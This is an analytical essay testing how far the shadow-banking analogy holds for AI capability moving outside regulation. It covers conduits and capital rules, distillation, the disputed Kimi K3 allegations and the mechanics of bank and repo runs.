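# Where the shadow banking analogy fails for AI capability migration

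## What does the comparison with shadow banking claim?

Some writers use the shadow banking analogy to predict what will happen if governments regulate some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and leave others alone. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, a large share of lending moved from banks, which faced strict rules, to firms and legal shells that faced few. These writers expect AI capability to move in the same way. The more strictly a government regulates the leading companies, the more of their systems' capabilities they expect to appear where the rules do not apply.

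In the study of regulation, the regulatory perimeter is the boundary between the firms, activities or models that a set of rules covers and those it doesn't. Leakage is activity or capability that ends up outside that boundary, including some that would have ended up there without the rule. Induced leakage is the part that the rule causes, and only that part counts against the rule.

### What banks do, and why governments regulate them

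A bank uses short-term borrowing to fund long-term loans. Depositors can withdraw their money on any day, while a mortgage funded by their deposits may have twenty years to go. The bank earns the difference between the interest it charges and the interest it pays, and the arrangement holds as long as most depositors leave their money where it is. A run is a rush by short-term creditors to withdraw because they expect others to withdraw first. It can bring down a bank whose loans are good, because the bank cannot turn those loans into cash quickly enough. Central banks therefore act as lenders of last resort, lending to solvent institutions when nobody else will.

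Governments also limit the risks that banks take. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) gives the usual justification, which is that a bank's owners collect the profits of risky lending in good years, while other banks and the wider economy bear part of the cost when many loans fail together. Without regulation, owners will borrow more against each dollar of their own money than is good for everyone else, and the prospect of a government rescue makes this worse. The main remedy is a capital requirement. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses first, so a bank with $8 of capital behind $100 of loans can lose $8 before any depositor or other lender loses money. Owners prefer to hold less capital because it costs them more than borrowed money.

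Shadow banking is bank-like lending funded by short-term borrowing, done outside bank regulation. By one estimate that Acharya and colleagues cite, it grew from almost nothing in 1980 to between $15 trillion and $20 trillion in assets by 2008. Of the many kinds of firm involved, the conduit shows most clearly how a rule can push lending outside bank regulation.

### One hundred dollars of loans

A conduit is a legal shell that a bank sets up to hold loans or securities. It buys assets that take three to five years to pay off and funds them by selling commercial paper, a short-term IOU that usually falls due within 30 days. When one batch falls due, the conduit sells another to repay it. The buyers are mostly money market funds, which invest savers' cash in debt they regard as very safe. They trust this paper because the bank behind the conduit guarantees it.

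A US bank that keeps $100 of ordinary loans on its own balance sheet needs about $8 of capital. (Regulators count these loans at full weight and safer assets at less.) When a bank moved such loans into a conduit and promised to stand behind the conduit's commercial paper, the capital it needed depended on the wording of the promise. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay the holders of the paper whatever happened to the loans. Regulators treated that as equivalent to keeping the loans, so the bank still needed about $8. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the loans were not in default. Regulators took this to cover a temporary shortage of cash rather than bad loans, and for years they required no capital for it.

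Four US regulators changed the figure in 2004. According to their joint release, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies Issue Final Rule on Capital Requirements for Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs* (2004), a liquidity guarantee of up to one year would count at a tenth of its face value from 30 September of that year, and the usual 8 percent capital requirement would apply to that amount. The requirement for a $100 guarantee was therefore 8 percent of $10, or 80 cents.

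| Where the $100 of loans sits | Share that counts | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | 100% | $8.00 |
| In a conduit, with a credit guarantee | 100% | $8.00 |
| In a conduit, with a liquidity guarantee of more than one year | 50% | $4.00 |
| In a conduit, with a liquidity guarantee of up to one year, from September 2004 | 10% | $0.80 |
| The same short guarantee before the interim and final rules | 0% | $0.00 |

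The bank's risk hardly changed between the first row and the fourth. Banks wrote the liquidity guarantees so that "default" depended on a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Commercial paper falls due in days or weeks, so if the loans began to go bad, the holders could decline to buy the next batch and collect from the bank long before the loans counted as in default. The guarantee was formally against a cash shortage, but in practice it insured the holders against bad loans. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging a business so that much the same risk falls under a lighter rule.

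Acharya and colleagues also work out whether conduits made sense for any other reason. They put the extra yearly cost of capital at 5 percent, so holding $8 of capital against $100 of assets costs a bank about 40 cents a year. The few banks that reported their conduit income separately earned around 10 cents a year on each $100, so a conduit with full capital would have lost about 30 cents. The calculation is rough and the income figure comes from only two banks, but the gap is wide enough that even a fairly large error wouldn't close it, so nearly all of this lending looks like induced leakage.

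The history also supports this. Conduit borrowing stopped growing in late 2001, when US accounting standard-setters responded to the collapse of the energy company Enron by starting a review that could have put conduits back on bank balance sheets. Growth resumed in late 2004, after regulators had settled on the one-tenth rule. Paper that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Timing is weak evidence during a credit boom, so the comparisons between banks matter more. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for loans in a conduit as for loans on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to total assets made more use of liquidity-guaranteed conduits. They showed no such tendency with credit guarantees, which saved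 no capital.

By January 2007, 301 conduits had $1.2 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Citigroup backed $93 billion of it, slightly more than its core capital. A bank that no longer needed $8 of capital for its first $100 of loans could use that $8 to support new ones. Acharya and Schnabl's *How Banks Played the Leverage "Game"* describes banks using the freed capital to make further loans, generally of lower quality, and placing those outside the perimeter as well.

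### Goodhart's boundary problem

While the crisis was still unfolding, the economist Charles Goodhart (2008) argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that any rule that effectively constrains regulated firms leaves them worse off than firms just outside the boundary, so business shifts outward. This happens even when the rule is well drafted. A rule that puts regulated firms at no disadvantage causes no shift, but it probably doesn't change what they do either.

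An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a set of reform proposals from the same period, explains why business moves outside regulation. Effective rules lower the return on regulated business. Customers and investors then find better terms elsewhere, and regulated firms open unregulated affiliates to keep the business, as banks did with conduits. The appendix applies the same reasoning to a popular proposal for "narrow banks", which would hold only very safe assets and would be the only institutions with government protection. Because safe assets earn little, narrow banks could pay depositors little, so the unprotected part of the system would outgrow them in ordinary times. In a crisis, creditors would move their money from the unprotected firms back to the protected ones, forcing the unprotected firms to sell their assets at whatever price they could get.

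The appendix argues that a government probably could not simply forbid links across the regulatory boundary. Foreign banks can supply credit that domestic banks are forbidden to supply, and if unregulated business stays more profitable for long enough, investors will find a way to fund it. Regulating every financial firm, or none, would abolish the boundary, but the appendix rejects both as unworkable. It instead recommends regulating the institutions whose failure would wreck an important market and letting the others fail if they must. Firms will respond by staying small enough to escape regulation, and where rules of this kind already exist, activity does cluster just under the threshold. The appendix considers this a success because the purpose was to have fewer firms that are too big to fail.

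The appendix describes two British cases of leakage, in which risky lending moved beyond the regulators' reach. Whether this worried the regulators depended on who would bear the losses. In the early 1970s, property lending shifted to "fringe banks" outside the main controls. The property market collapsed in late 1973, the Bank of England organised a rescue of the better fringe banks, and Parliament extended the perimeter to all banks in 1979. Later, foreign banks rather than British ones financed the Canary Wharf office development in London, and British regulators were relieved because any losses would fall on other countries' banking systems.

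### The lines that AI rules draw

In the AI version of the boundary problem, the rules apply to models, which consist mainly of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. The developer of a hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets users reach the model over the internet. It can therefore refuse a request, watch for misuse or switch the service off. With an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, anyone can download the weights.

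Capability migration occurs when abilities first seen in systems inside the regulatory perimeter appear in systems outside it. Outsiders may arrive at an ability through their own research or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A leading hosted model's head start is the time it takes for a capability that first appeared in that model to appear in an open-weight model.

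Lawmakers have drawn the perimeter in several ways. The European Union's AI Act applies its rules for general-purpose models to those that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attack and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

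All of these lines have gaps. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper on adapting bank rules for AI, points out that tools a laboratory builds only for its own use remain largely outside any formal regime. More basically, compute and revenue are only proxies for what lawmakers care about, which is what a model can do and who can access it. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can reach a given level of ability with less compute, and a small company can publish a very capable model. Bank regulators had a similar difficulty with the liquidity guarantee, because they could easily check its legal wording but not the underlying risk.

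### The analogy at its strongest

The argument for the analogy is that safety rules lower the return on being inside the regulatory perimeter. Compliance takes money and time, and a hosted model that refuses dangerous requests loses the customers who wanted them answered, along with some who had harmless reasons for asking. An open-weight model carries fewer of these burdens, and a user can often remove whatever restrictions its developer built in. The lower return is enough to start Goodhart's mechanism, and stricter rules strengthen the incentive to move outside the perimeter.

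The comparison is stronger because the unregulated side depends on regulated firms. Conduits could sell their commercial paper because regulated banks guaranteed it. An open-weight developer that distils a hosted model likewise depends on a regulated firm, whose research and computing produced the ability being copied. In both cases, the unregulated side would look quite different if the regulated firms did not exist. The links are also hard to cut, because the regulated AI firm earns its revenue by selling answers to the public and a distiller can pose as an ordinary customer.

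According to the appendix on the boundary problem, supervisors know less about firms outside the regulatory boundary, and those firms may manage their risks worse. Many supervisors did not grasp how far banks relied on conduits until 2007. Similarly, a government that closely watches a handful of AI laboratories could have excellent reports on hosted models and still know very little about what people are doing with downloaded ones.

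If all this holds, a strict rule may leave total risk unchanged, or even raise it, while making the regulated firms look safer. But the argument depends on more than the incentive to cross the regulatory line. In shadow banking, a definite quantity of lending left the banks' books, short-term creditors could withdraw their money, losses returned to firms that regulators already supervised, and central banks had money to lend in the crisis. The comparison may hold for incentives and still fail on any of these points. It is also uncertain how much of the migration the rules caused. Developers were publishing weights years before any of these statutes took effect, so the stock of open-weight models is a poor measure of what the rules have displaced.

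### Mehta's bank rules for AI, and where he says they stop

Pranav Mehta, of MATS Research in Berkeley, has tried in some detail to apply bank regulation to AI, and he says openly where it does not fit. He wants to catch dangers that build up across several laboratories at once, which is a different concern from leakage. His proposal covers only the systems that laboratories run internally and leaves released products for a later stage. He takes six mechanisms from Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the 2008 crisis, and looks for a counterpart to each in AI.

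| Bank mechanism | Purpose in banking | Mehta's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | More capital behind riskier assets | More testing and outside audit for riskier deployments |
| Extra rules for systemically important banks | Tighter limits where one failure would threaten the system | A top tier of laboratories and major compute providers under the strictest standards |
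| Counter-cyclical buffers | More capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when capabilities advance quickly |
| Public disclosure | Lets outsiders compare banks | Published compute use, test results and incident counts |
| "Living wills" | A plan for winding up a failing bank | A plan for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Technical staff at the central bank | Supervisors can check a bank's figures | A government unit with its own machine-learning experts |

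The counterpart to bank capital depends on three measurements. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the model's training compute. A is its autonomy and R its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1 would have a score equal to 5 percent of its training compute. The second measurement is hours of expert testing, which count for more when the testers are independent and have deeper access. In the illustrative figures, an hour with full access to the model's weights counts five times as much as an hour through the public interface. The third measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. A poor result on any of them leads to tighter controls,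 such as network isolation, restrictions on the tools a model may use, or slower deployment.

Nobody has tried this proposal yet. Mehta reports no experiments and describes the access weights as placeholders. More important for leakage, each control needs an operator who can apply it. A laboratory can cut its own model off from a network, or score it again when more people start using it. Once strangers hold the model's weights, the developer can do neither, and it cannot observe R. Mehta does include leakage among the proposal's possible failures. Uneven adoption could create havens with weak rules, and heavy rules could drive work underground, which he calls "shadow AI". He suggests countering these with common international standards, export controls and a perimeter that moves with the leading projects. He leaves the problem of developers who refuse to comply for future work.

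He then lists four places where the comparison with banking breaks.

AI capability is not a conserved quantity. Loans appear in accounts that have to balance, which auditors can check, but there are no equivalent accounts for AI capability. Mehta treats this mainly as a measurement problem. The problem is more fundamental for leakage, because a loan that moves to a conduit leaves the bank's books, whereas copying an ability leaves the original in place.

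Second, he argues that the analogy fails because no market continuously prices the risk that a laboratory creates, whereas a bank's lenders and trading partners can charge more or withdraw when they grow nervous. This contrast is real but easy to overstate. Until the run of August 2007, investors lent to conduits at close to the riskless rate, so market prices gave regulators little warning of the risk in shadow banking.

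The third difference is speed. Credit cycles last for years, while AI capabilities can change markedly within weeks or quarters, so a supervisor has far less time to notice a problem and decide what to do. The fourth difference is that AI has no lender of last resort. When bank buffers fail, a central bank can supply vast amounts of cash. Mehta sees no comparable tool for use after a harmful AI system has spread, and concludes that more of the protection has to come from precautions taken beforehand.

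Mehta raises the objection that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could give false assurance without the conditions that make them work there. He replies that he is borrowing what the bank rules do rather than their exact form, and that pilot exercises would show whether the measurements are any good. This is a fair defence of running the pilots, but it gives a government no reason to rely on the measurements before the pilots have taken place.

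His four breaks also bear on released models, and the following sections test them in that setting. Conservation comes first because the word "migration" suggests that something departs. The missing market price goes with runs, since both depend on whether anyone has lent money that they can withdraw. The lack of a rescuer needs separate treatment, and speed matters most for the length of the head start. Published weights also raise questions that hardly arise for a system inside a laboratory: whether anyone can recall a capability, who bears the loss when a leaked model does harm, and what a government can still control once copies exist. The answers determine how strict a rule should be when its makers know that it will leak.

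## Does AI capability leave the regulated firms, or is it copied?

An AI developer keeps its model when someone else copies it, so "migration" is a misleading word for AI capability. The word is fair for much of the lending before 2008, because a bank that sells a loan no longer has it.

Two short relations express the difference. For lending, let B be the amount inside the regulatory perimeter, S the amount outside and T the total:

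B + S = T

If the total stays the same, every dollar that S gains is a dollar that B loses. AI capability has no such total. Let I(t) be the capability of the best regulated model in month t, and O(t) that of the best model outside the perimeter. If outsiders progress by copying, then

O(t) = I(t − h)

where h is the head start in months. With a head start of six months, outside models can do in July what regulated models could do in January. If outsiders rely on their own research, then

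O(t) = R(t)

where R(t) is whatever level their own staff, data and computing power have reached. The regulated firms' level doesn't appear in this version at all. Many developers probably do some of both. Treating capability as a single level is also a simplification, since a model can match the leaders at one task and trail them at another.

### How much lending moved, and how much was new

Some loans passed intact from a bank to a buyer outside bank regulation. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) traced such sales using US regulators' confidential register of syndicated loans, which are large corporate loans shared by several lenders. The register lists each lender's share at the end of every year. In 13,061 cases between 2002 and 2014, exactly one US bank left a loan and one new lender took over a share of the same size. For term loans, which pay out a fixed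 sum, about 70 percent of these sales went to nonbanks, meaning lenders without insured deposits. For credit lines, which a company draws on when it needs cash, about 92 percent went to other banks.

A bank may sell a loan because the borrower is in trouble rather than because of regulation. To separate these causes, Irani and colleagues compared banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year. The banks shared the same borrower, so the borrower's troubles cannot explain why one bank sold and another did not. Banks with less capital sold more, especially loans that were already going bad, for which the rules required more capital. When the capital of the banks in a loan was one standard deviation lower, the nonbank share of that loan was 3.25 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about 14 percent of the average nonbank share.

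Irani and colleagues ran a further test using the American version of the Basel III bank standards, whose unexpected details left some banks short of capital for reasons unrelated to their corporate lending. These banks also sold more loans, and nonbanks again bought them. Over the whole period, the nonbank share of term loans rose from about 20 percent to about 70 percent, a rise that Irani and colleagues attribute only partly to bank capital.

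The evidence on home loans concerns who makes new loans rather than who buys existing ones. Shadow banks' share of new US mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) examines four burdens that grew heavier for banks in those years: capital requirements, the treatment of mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect a borrower's payments for a fee), lawsuits over mortgages, and a change of supervisor for some lenders after one federal agency closed. Each burden was heavier in some parts of the country than in others. The paper uses a method called difference in differences, which compares the change in shadow banks' share where a burden was heavy with the change elsewhere, so that anything affecting the whole country equally cancels out.

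In all four comparisons, banks lent less where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. Using a separate model of the mortgage market, Buchak and colleagues attributed about 60 percent of shadow-bank growth to regulation and about 30 percent to technology, mainly online "fintech" lenders. The 60 percent is a rough estimate of induced leakage. According to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, a May 2017 draft put the two shares at up to 55 percent and 35 percent.

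These results show that lending isn't strictly conserved either. If banks cut their lending in a district by $100 million and shadow banks add $60 million, then $60 million has moved and $40 million has disappeared. The growth that came from technology would have happened without the rules, and some of it may have been lending that no bank would have done. The conduits before 2008 raised the total, since banks used the capital they saved to make more loans. B + S = T holds on any given day because it only adds up existing loans, but the assumption that a new rule leaves T unchanged is an approximation. Even so, a regulator with a register like the one for syndicated loans can see which lender holds each share and check whether a loan that left one balance sheet turned up on another.

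### How capability gets outside

The most direct route is publication. A regulated developer that publishes its weights puts the capability outside the perimeter at once, and h falls to zero. The choice is the developer's, though a government may be able to restrict it. A developer outside the perimeter can also publish, which makes its model's abilities available to anyone who can run it. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, and their government may soon limit what they release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding AI models to the country's list of export-controlled technologies, with compulsory registration of covered exports in the meantime. Exporting a model is harder to define than exporting a metal, so the effect on free downloads is uncertain.

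Distillation takes more work because a developer must put many questions to a stronger model, the "teacher", and then train its own model, the "student", on the answers. In the textbook version, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which carry more information than the finished answer. A customer of a hosted model usually gets only the text.

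Distillation is a common technique. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) pointed out that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from its own larger ones, and that academics commonly distil commercial models for research. The current dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission and on a large scale. In either case, the student model needs a teacher model to query, and distillation alone won't give it abilities the teacher lacks. This route therefore depends on the regulated firms whenever the teacher model is theirs.

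People disagree about how much of the AI capability outside the regulated firms comes from distillation. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency and two other agencies published an advisory that, according to an NSA notice, accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes its claim that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. But Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026), said that distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the leaders and as more of the training consists of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward rather than by imitation. He argued that if copying answers were enough, everyone could by now have caught up with Kimi K3 or GLM,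 a rival Chinese model, by distilling them. This argument has some force for GLM, but K3 was about a week old when he made it, so nobody had had time to try.

Independent training requires chips, electricity and skilled people, but not access to the regulated firms' models. A government can restrict the chips, but that is a separate policy. A safety rule on leading developers does not by itself prevent others from training their own models.

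Stealing a model's weights would give outsiders an exact copy with no training and almost no delay. This route depends entirely on the regulated firms, which build the model and determine how well it is guarded. Yusuf Mahmood listed ordinary economic theft and espionage alongside distillation as ways of acquiring American AI in written testimony to a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. His account of distillation relies on a specific accusation by OpenAI that its outputs were copied, which is not evidence that anyone has taken a leading model's weights. American officials often call distillation "theft", which makes it easy to confuse with stealing weights.

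### The dispute over Kimi K3

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), Anthropic said the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with the models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. On 1 July Anthropic made its most powerful model, Fable 5, publicly available. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, at first only as a hosted model.

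Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in an early blind comparison preferred K3 to every leading American model, including Fable 5, for building the visible parts of websites and apps. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* describes a joint British and American government test that placed K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other leading models.

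On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform to do this and switched between several access methods to avoid detection. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports a further claim that Moonshot obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips, accessed them through Thailand and may have trained the model on them. That claim concerns computing power, which Moonshot would have needed whether or not it copied another model.

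China denied the accusation. Its embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". In a later statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the Ministry of Commerce said that the United States had no actual evidence and had ignored the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. It also said that many American companies distil Chinese models. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

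The short interval is the best argument against Kratsios's specific claim. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, told reporters that nobody could collect that much data from Fable, train a model on it and release the result in two weeks. His objection assumes that Moonshot had no access to Fable before 1 July, and it doesn't apply to older Claude models, which Moonshot could have been querying for months. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers doubted the accusation, pointing to a lack of evidence for any distillation claim.

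Some evidence suggests that Kimi K3 was trained on text written by Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude, and an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which K3 did so in a significant share of its answers. A model is likely to pick up this habit from Claude's text in its training data. But the habit does not show which Claude model wrote the text, or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately or got it from the public internet by accident.

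Anthropic gave more detail in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to the summary in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly passed about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, most of them to Opus, a different model from Fable. These figures make it much more plausible that Moonshot used Claude heavily, and they avoid the timing objection because the exchanges began in May. But they are still one company's attribution of traffic to a competitor, made while that company wants the government to act. Some of the exchanges also took place after K3's launch, too late to influence the version that developers tested on 16 July.

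On 27 July Moonshot published the weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that developers anywhere could then use, copy, modify and distribute the model. The launch, the early rankings and the publication are documented. Moonshot probably trained on a good deal of Claude's output, though it has not admitted this. The allegation that it distilled Fable in particular is unproven, and the dates make it doubtful.

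Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from any of this. In the broadcaster DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributed much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. Her comment and the opposing statements from Washington are judgements rather than measurements. K3 could owe most of its level to either I(t − h) or R(t).

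### What the regulated firms keep

Anthropic still has Claude, whatever Moonshot took from it. When a bank sells a bad loan outright, the risk moves to the buyer and the bank becomes safer. An AI developer whose model is copied still has the same models and poses the same risks, so copying adds danger outside the regulated firms without reducing the danger inside them. The rules also still cover every model they covered before. A government that requires Anthropic to test its models for dangerous abilities still gets the same tests after K3.

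Customers can move, as they do in banking. When a company moves its programming work from Claude to K3, Anthropic loses the revenue. If the work is harmless, the move has little effect on safety. It matters more when a customer leaves because the hosted model refused a dangerous request, since the safeguard no longer constrains the person it was meant for.

### Why nobody can read leakage off the accounts

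A regulated model does not shrink when someone copies it, so a supervisor has no missing quantity to trace. The closest substitute is the developer's record of suspicious exchanges, which measures attempts to copy rather than ability gained. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, over six times its figure for Moonshot. Yet experts in July described Moonshot's K3 as the most advanced open-weight model so far. A government that wants to know what capability exists outside the regulatory perimeter has to test the models there directly, as the British and American institutes did with K3. Even a good test measures only how capable a model is, and does not show where that capability came from.

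### What happens outside when a rule slows the inside

Suppose the best regulated model scores 100 on some test and gains 2 points a month, while the best outside model is six months behind, at 88. A new rule then cuts the regulated firms' progress to 1 point a month. These invented figures illustrate how the rule affects an outside developer that only copies and one that works entirely alone.

| Months after the rule | Regulated, without the rule | Regulated, with the rule | Outside, by copying | Outside, independent |
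|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| 6 | 112 | 106 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 124 | 112 | 106 | 112 |
| 18 | 136 | 118 | 112 | 124 |

For the first six months, the rule has no effect outside the regulated firms, because the copier is still catching up with what they did before the rule. After a year, the copier scores 106 instead of the 112 it would have reached without the rule. The independent developer reaches 112 with or without the rule, which puts it level with the regulated firms, and six months later it is ahead of them. The copier always stays six months behind the regulated firms, although the gap in scores falls from 12 points to 6.

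Real developers seem to fall between the two. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from late November, says that American companies' safeguards against distillation have slowed both Moonshot and Z.AI, the maker of GLM. Partly for this reason, Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model. The sources are anonymous, and the safeguards' effect on future releases is hard to separate from that of new American limits on overseas computing power, which took effect the same month. But if the sources are right, distillation was contributing something that the companies could not quickly replace, which counts against the view that their progress is wholly independent. The report also qualifies the prediction in Uren's July commentary, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), because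 the United States can apparently slow distillation even if it may not be able to stop it.

Unlike a rule that slows the regulated firms, these safeguards lengthen h without changing I(t), so the leading developers give up no progress. But a copier can switch to another developer's models. According to one of the sources in The Business Times, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. The protection is therefore only as good as that of the least guarded model worth copying, which is an argument for applying the same requirement to every leading developer.

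Limits on computing power affect R(t) instead. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and one person with knowledge of its operations said that losing that access entirely could extend the usual six months between its major releases to twelve or more. Slowing an independent developer requires a measure of this kind, because nothing that happens to Claude will slow it.

There is no estimate for AI like the 60 percent that Buchak and colleagues attributed to regulation in mortgage lending. Producing one would require comparing otherwise similar developers that face different rules, and the few leading laboratories differ in almost everything. K3 shows that a very capable model can appear outside the leading American firms, but it does not show that safety rules caused this. Moonshot did not begin as a regulated American laboratory and then leave to escape a safety rule. The advantage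 The Business Times describes is that Chinese companies could build competitive models far more cheaply, and that incentive would exist without any safety rules.

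## Can leaked AI capability cause a run, and who bears the loss?

Lending outside bank regulation grew for years before 2007 without causing much alarm. It became a crisis when short-term creditors withdrew their money within days of one another. Published AI models cannot fail in this way, because a person who downloads a model has lent its developer nothing and has nothing to withdraw. That removes one danger, but it also means that no run will expose a problem people have overlooked, as happened in 2007. Most of the losses then fell on banks that had agreed to bear them, whereas no one has agreed to bear the losses from leaked capability.

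### How a run works

Economists usually explain runs with the model in Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), which needs three conditions. First, depositors can demand their money in full at any time. Second, the bank holds loans that it cannot sell quickly at a high price, as *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains. Third, depositors who withdraw early are paid in full, while latecomers share what is left.

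An example with invented figures shows how these conditions work together. One hundred depositors each put $1 into a bank, which lends out the whole $100. The loans will pay $110 in a year, but a bank that needs cash today can sell them for only 80 cents on the dollar. It therefore has to sell $1.25 of loans for every depositor who leaves. If n depositors withdraw today, and n is no more than 80, each of the others receives next year

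1.1 × (100 − 1.25n) / (100 − n)

| Depositors who withdraw today | What each of them gets | What each of the others gets in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $1.10 |
| 20 | $1.00 | $1.03 |
| 40 | $1.00 | $0.92 |
| 60 | $1.00 | $0.69 |
| 80 | $1.00 | $0.00 |

Waiting pays as long as no more than 26 people withdraw. Beyond that number, those who wait get back less than their dollar, so anyone who expects more than 26 withdrawals should withdraw too. If all 100 try to withdraw, the last 20 get nothing. Either outcome sustains itself, because nobody gains by doing the opposite of everyone else. The loans are equally good in both cases, but the run turns $110 of future repayments into $80 of cash. Diamond and Dybvig's central point is that a run can happen without bad lending and do real damage of its own.

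### The runs of 2007 and 2008

Mortgage defaults rose throughout 2007. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas halted withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage-backed securities, saying it could no longer value some of their assets fairly. Managers of the money market funds that had been buying conduits' commercial paper grew worried and began to refuse new batches. According to Acharya and colleagues, the premium conduits paid to borrow overnight, over the rate US banks charged each other, rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points within a day. The paper outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Its average maturity fell from 32 days to 15, so the investors who stayed could also leave sooner. Conduits with the weakest bank guarantees had the most trouble selling new paper.

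Another run took place in the market for repurchase agreements, or "repo", in which a borrower sells a security and promises to buy it back. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) gives the example of a bank that sells a bond worth $100 for $80 and agrees to repurchase it for $88. If the bank defaults, the lender keeps the bond. The gap between the bond's value and the loan, here 20 percent, is called a haircut. A nervous lender can raise the haircut, which has the same effect as withdrawing part of a deposit.

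Gorton and Metrick's index of average haircuts rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008. In their example of a $10 trillion market, a rise in haircuts from zero to 20 percent leaves borrowers $2 trillion short. Borrowers then have to sell securities, which lowers prices and gives lenders a reason to raise haircuts again.

Their evidence concerned the terms of the loans more than the amounts. *Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) uses data on lending by money market funds and securities lenders. Repo backed by private asset-backed securities almost disappeared between the second quarters of 2007 and 2009, but it fell by only $182 billion, while asset-backed commercial paper fell by $662 billion. The loss of repo funding hit a few important firms hard, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, and the paper has no figures for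 repo between dealers and hedge funds. Still, on the available evidence, the conduits that issued asset-backed commercial paper mattered more, and they were the part of shadow banking that capital rules had done most to encourage.

The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund in New York, is the clearest example of the advantage of leaving first. Such funds kept their share price at $1 as long as the holdings behind each share were worth within half a cent of that. An investor who left when a share was worth 99.6 cents still received $1, at the expense of those who stayed. *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012), by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US regulators, describes this as a free option for the first to leave.

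Of the fund's $62 billion in assets, $785 million, just over 1 percent, was debt issued by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008, and the next day the fund cut its share price to 97 cents. The Los Angeles Times' *Money market fund ‘breaks the buck’ on Lehman IOUs* (2008) reported that the fund's assets had fallen by more than 60 percent since Sunday and that it would take up to seven days to pay departing investors. By Friday the fund was asking to suspend redemptions altogether, according to InvestmentNews' *The Reserve to halt redemptions on funds* (2008).

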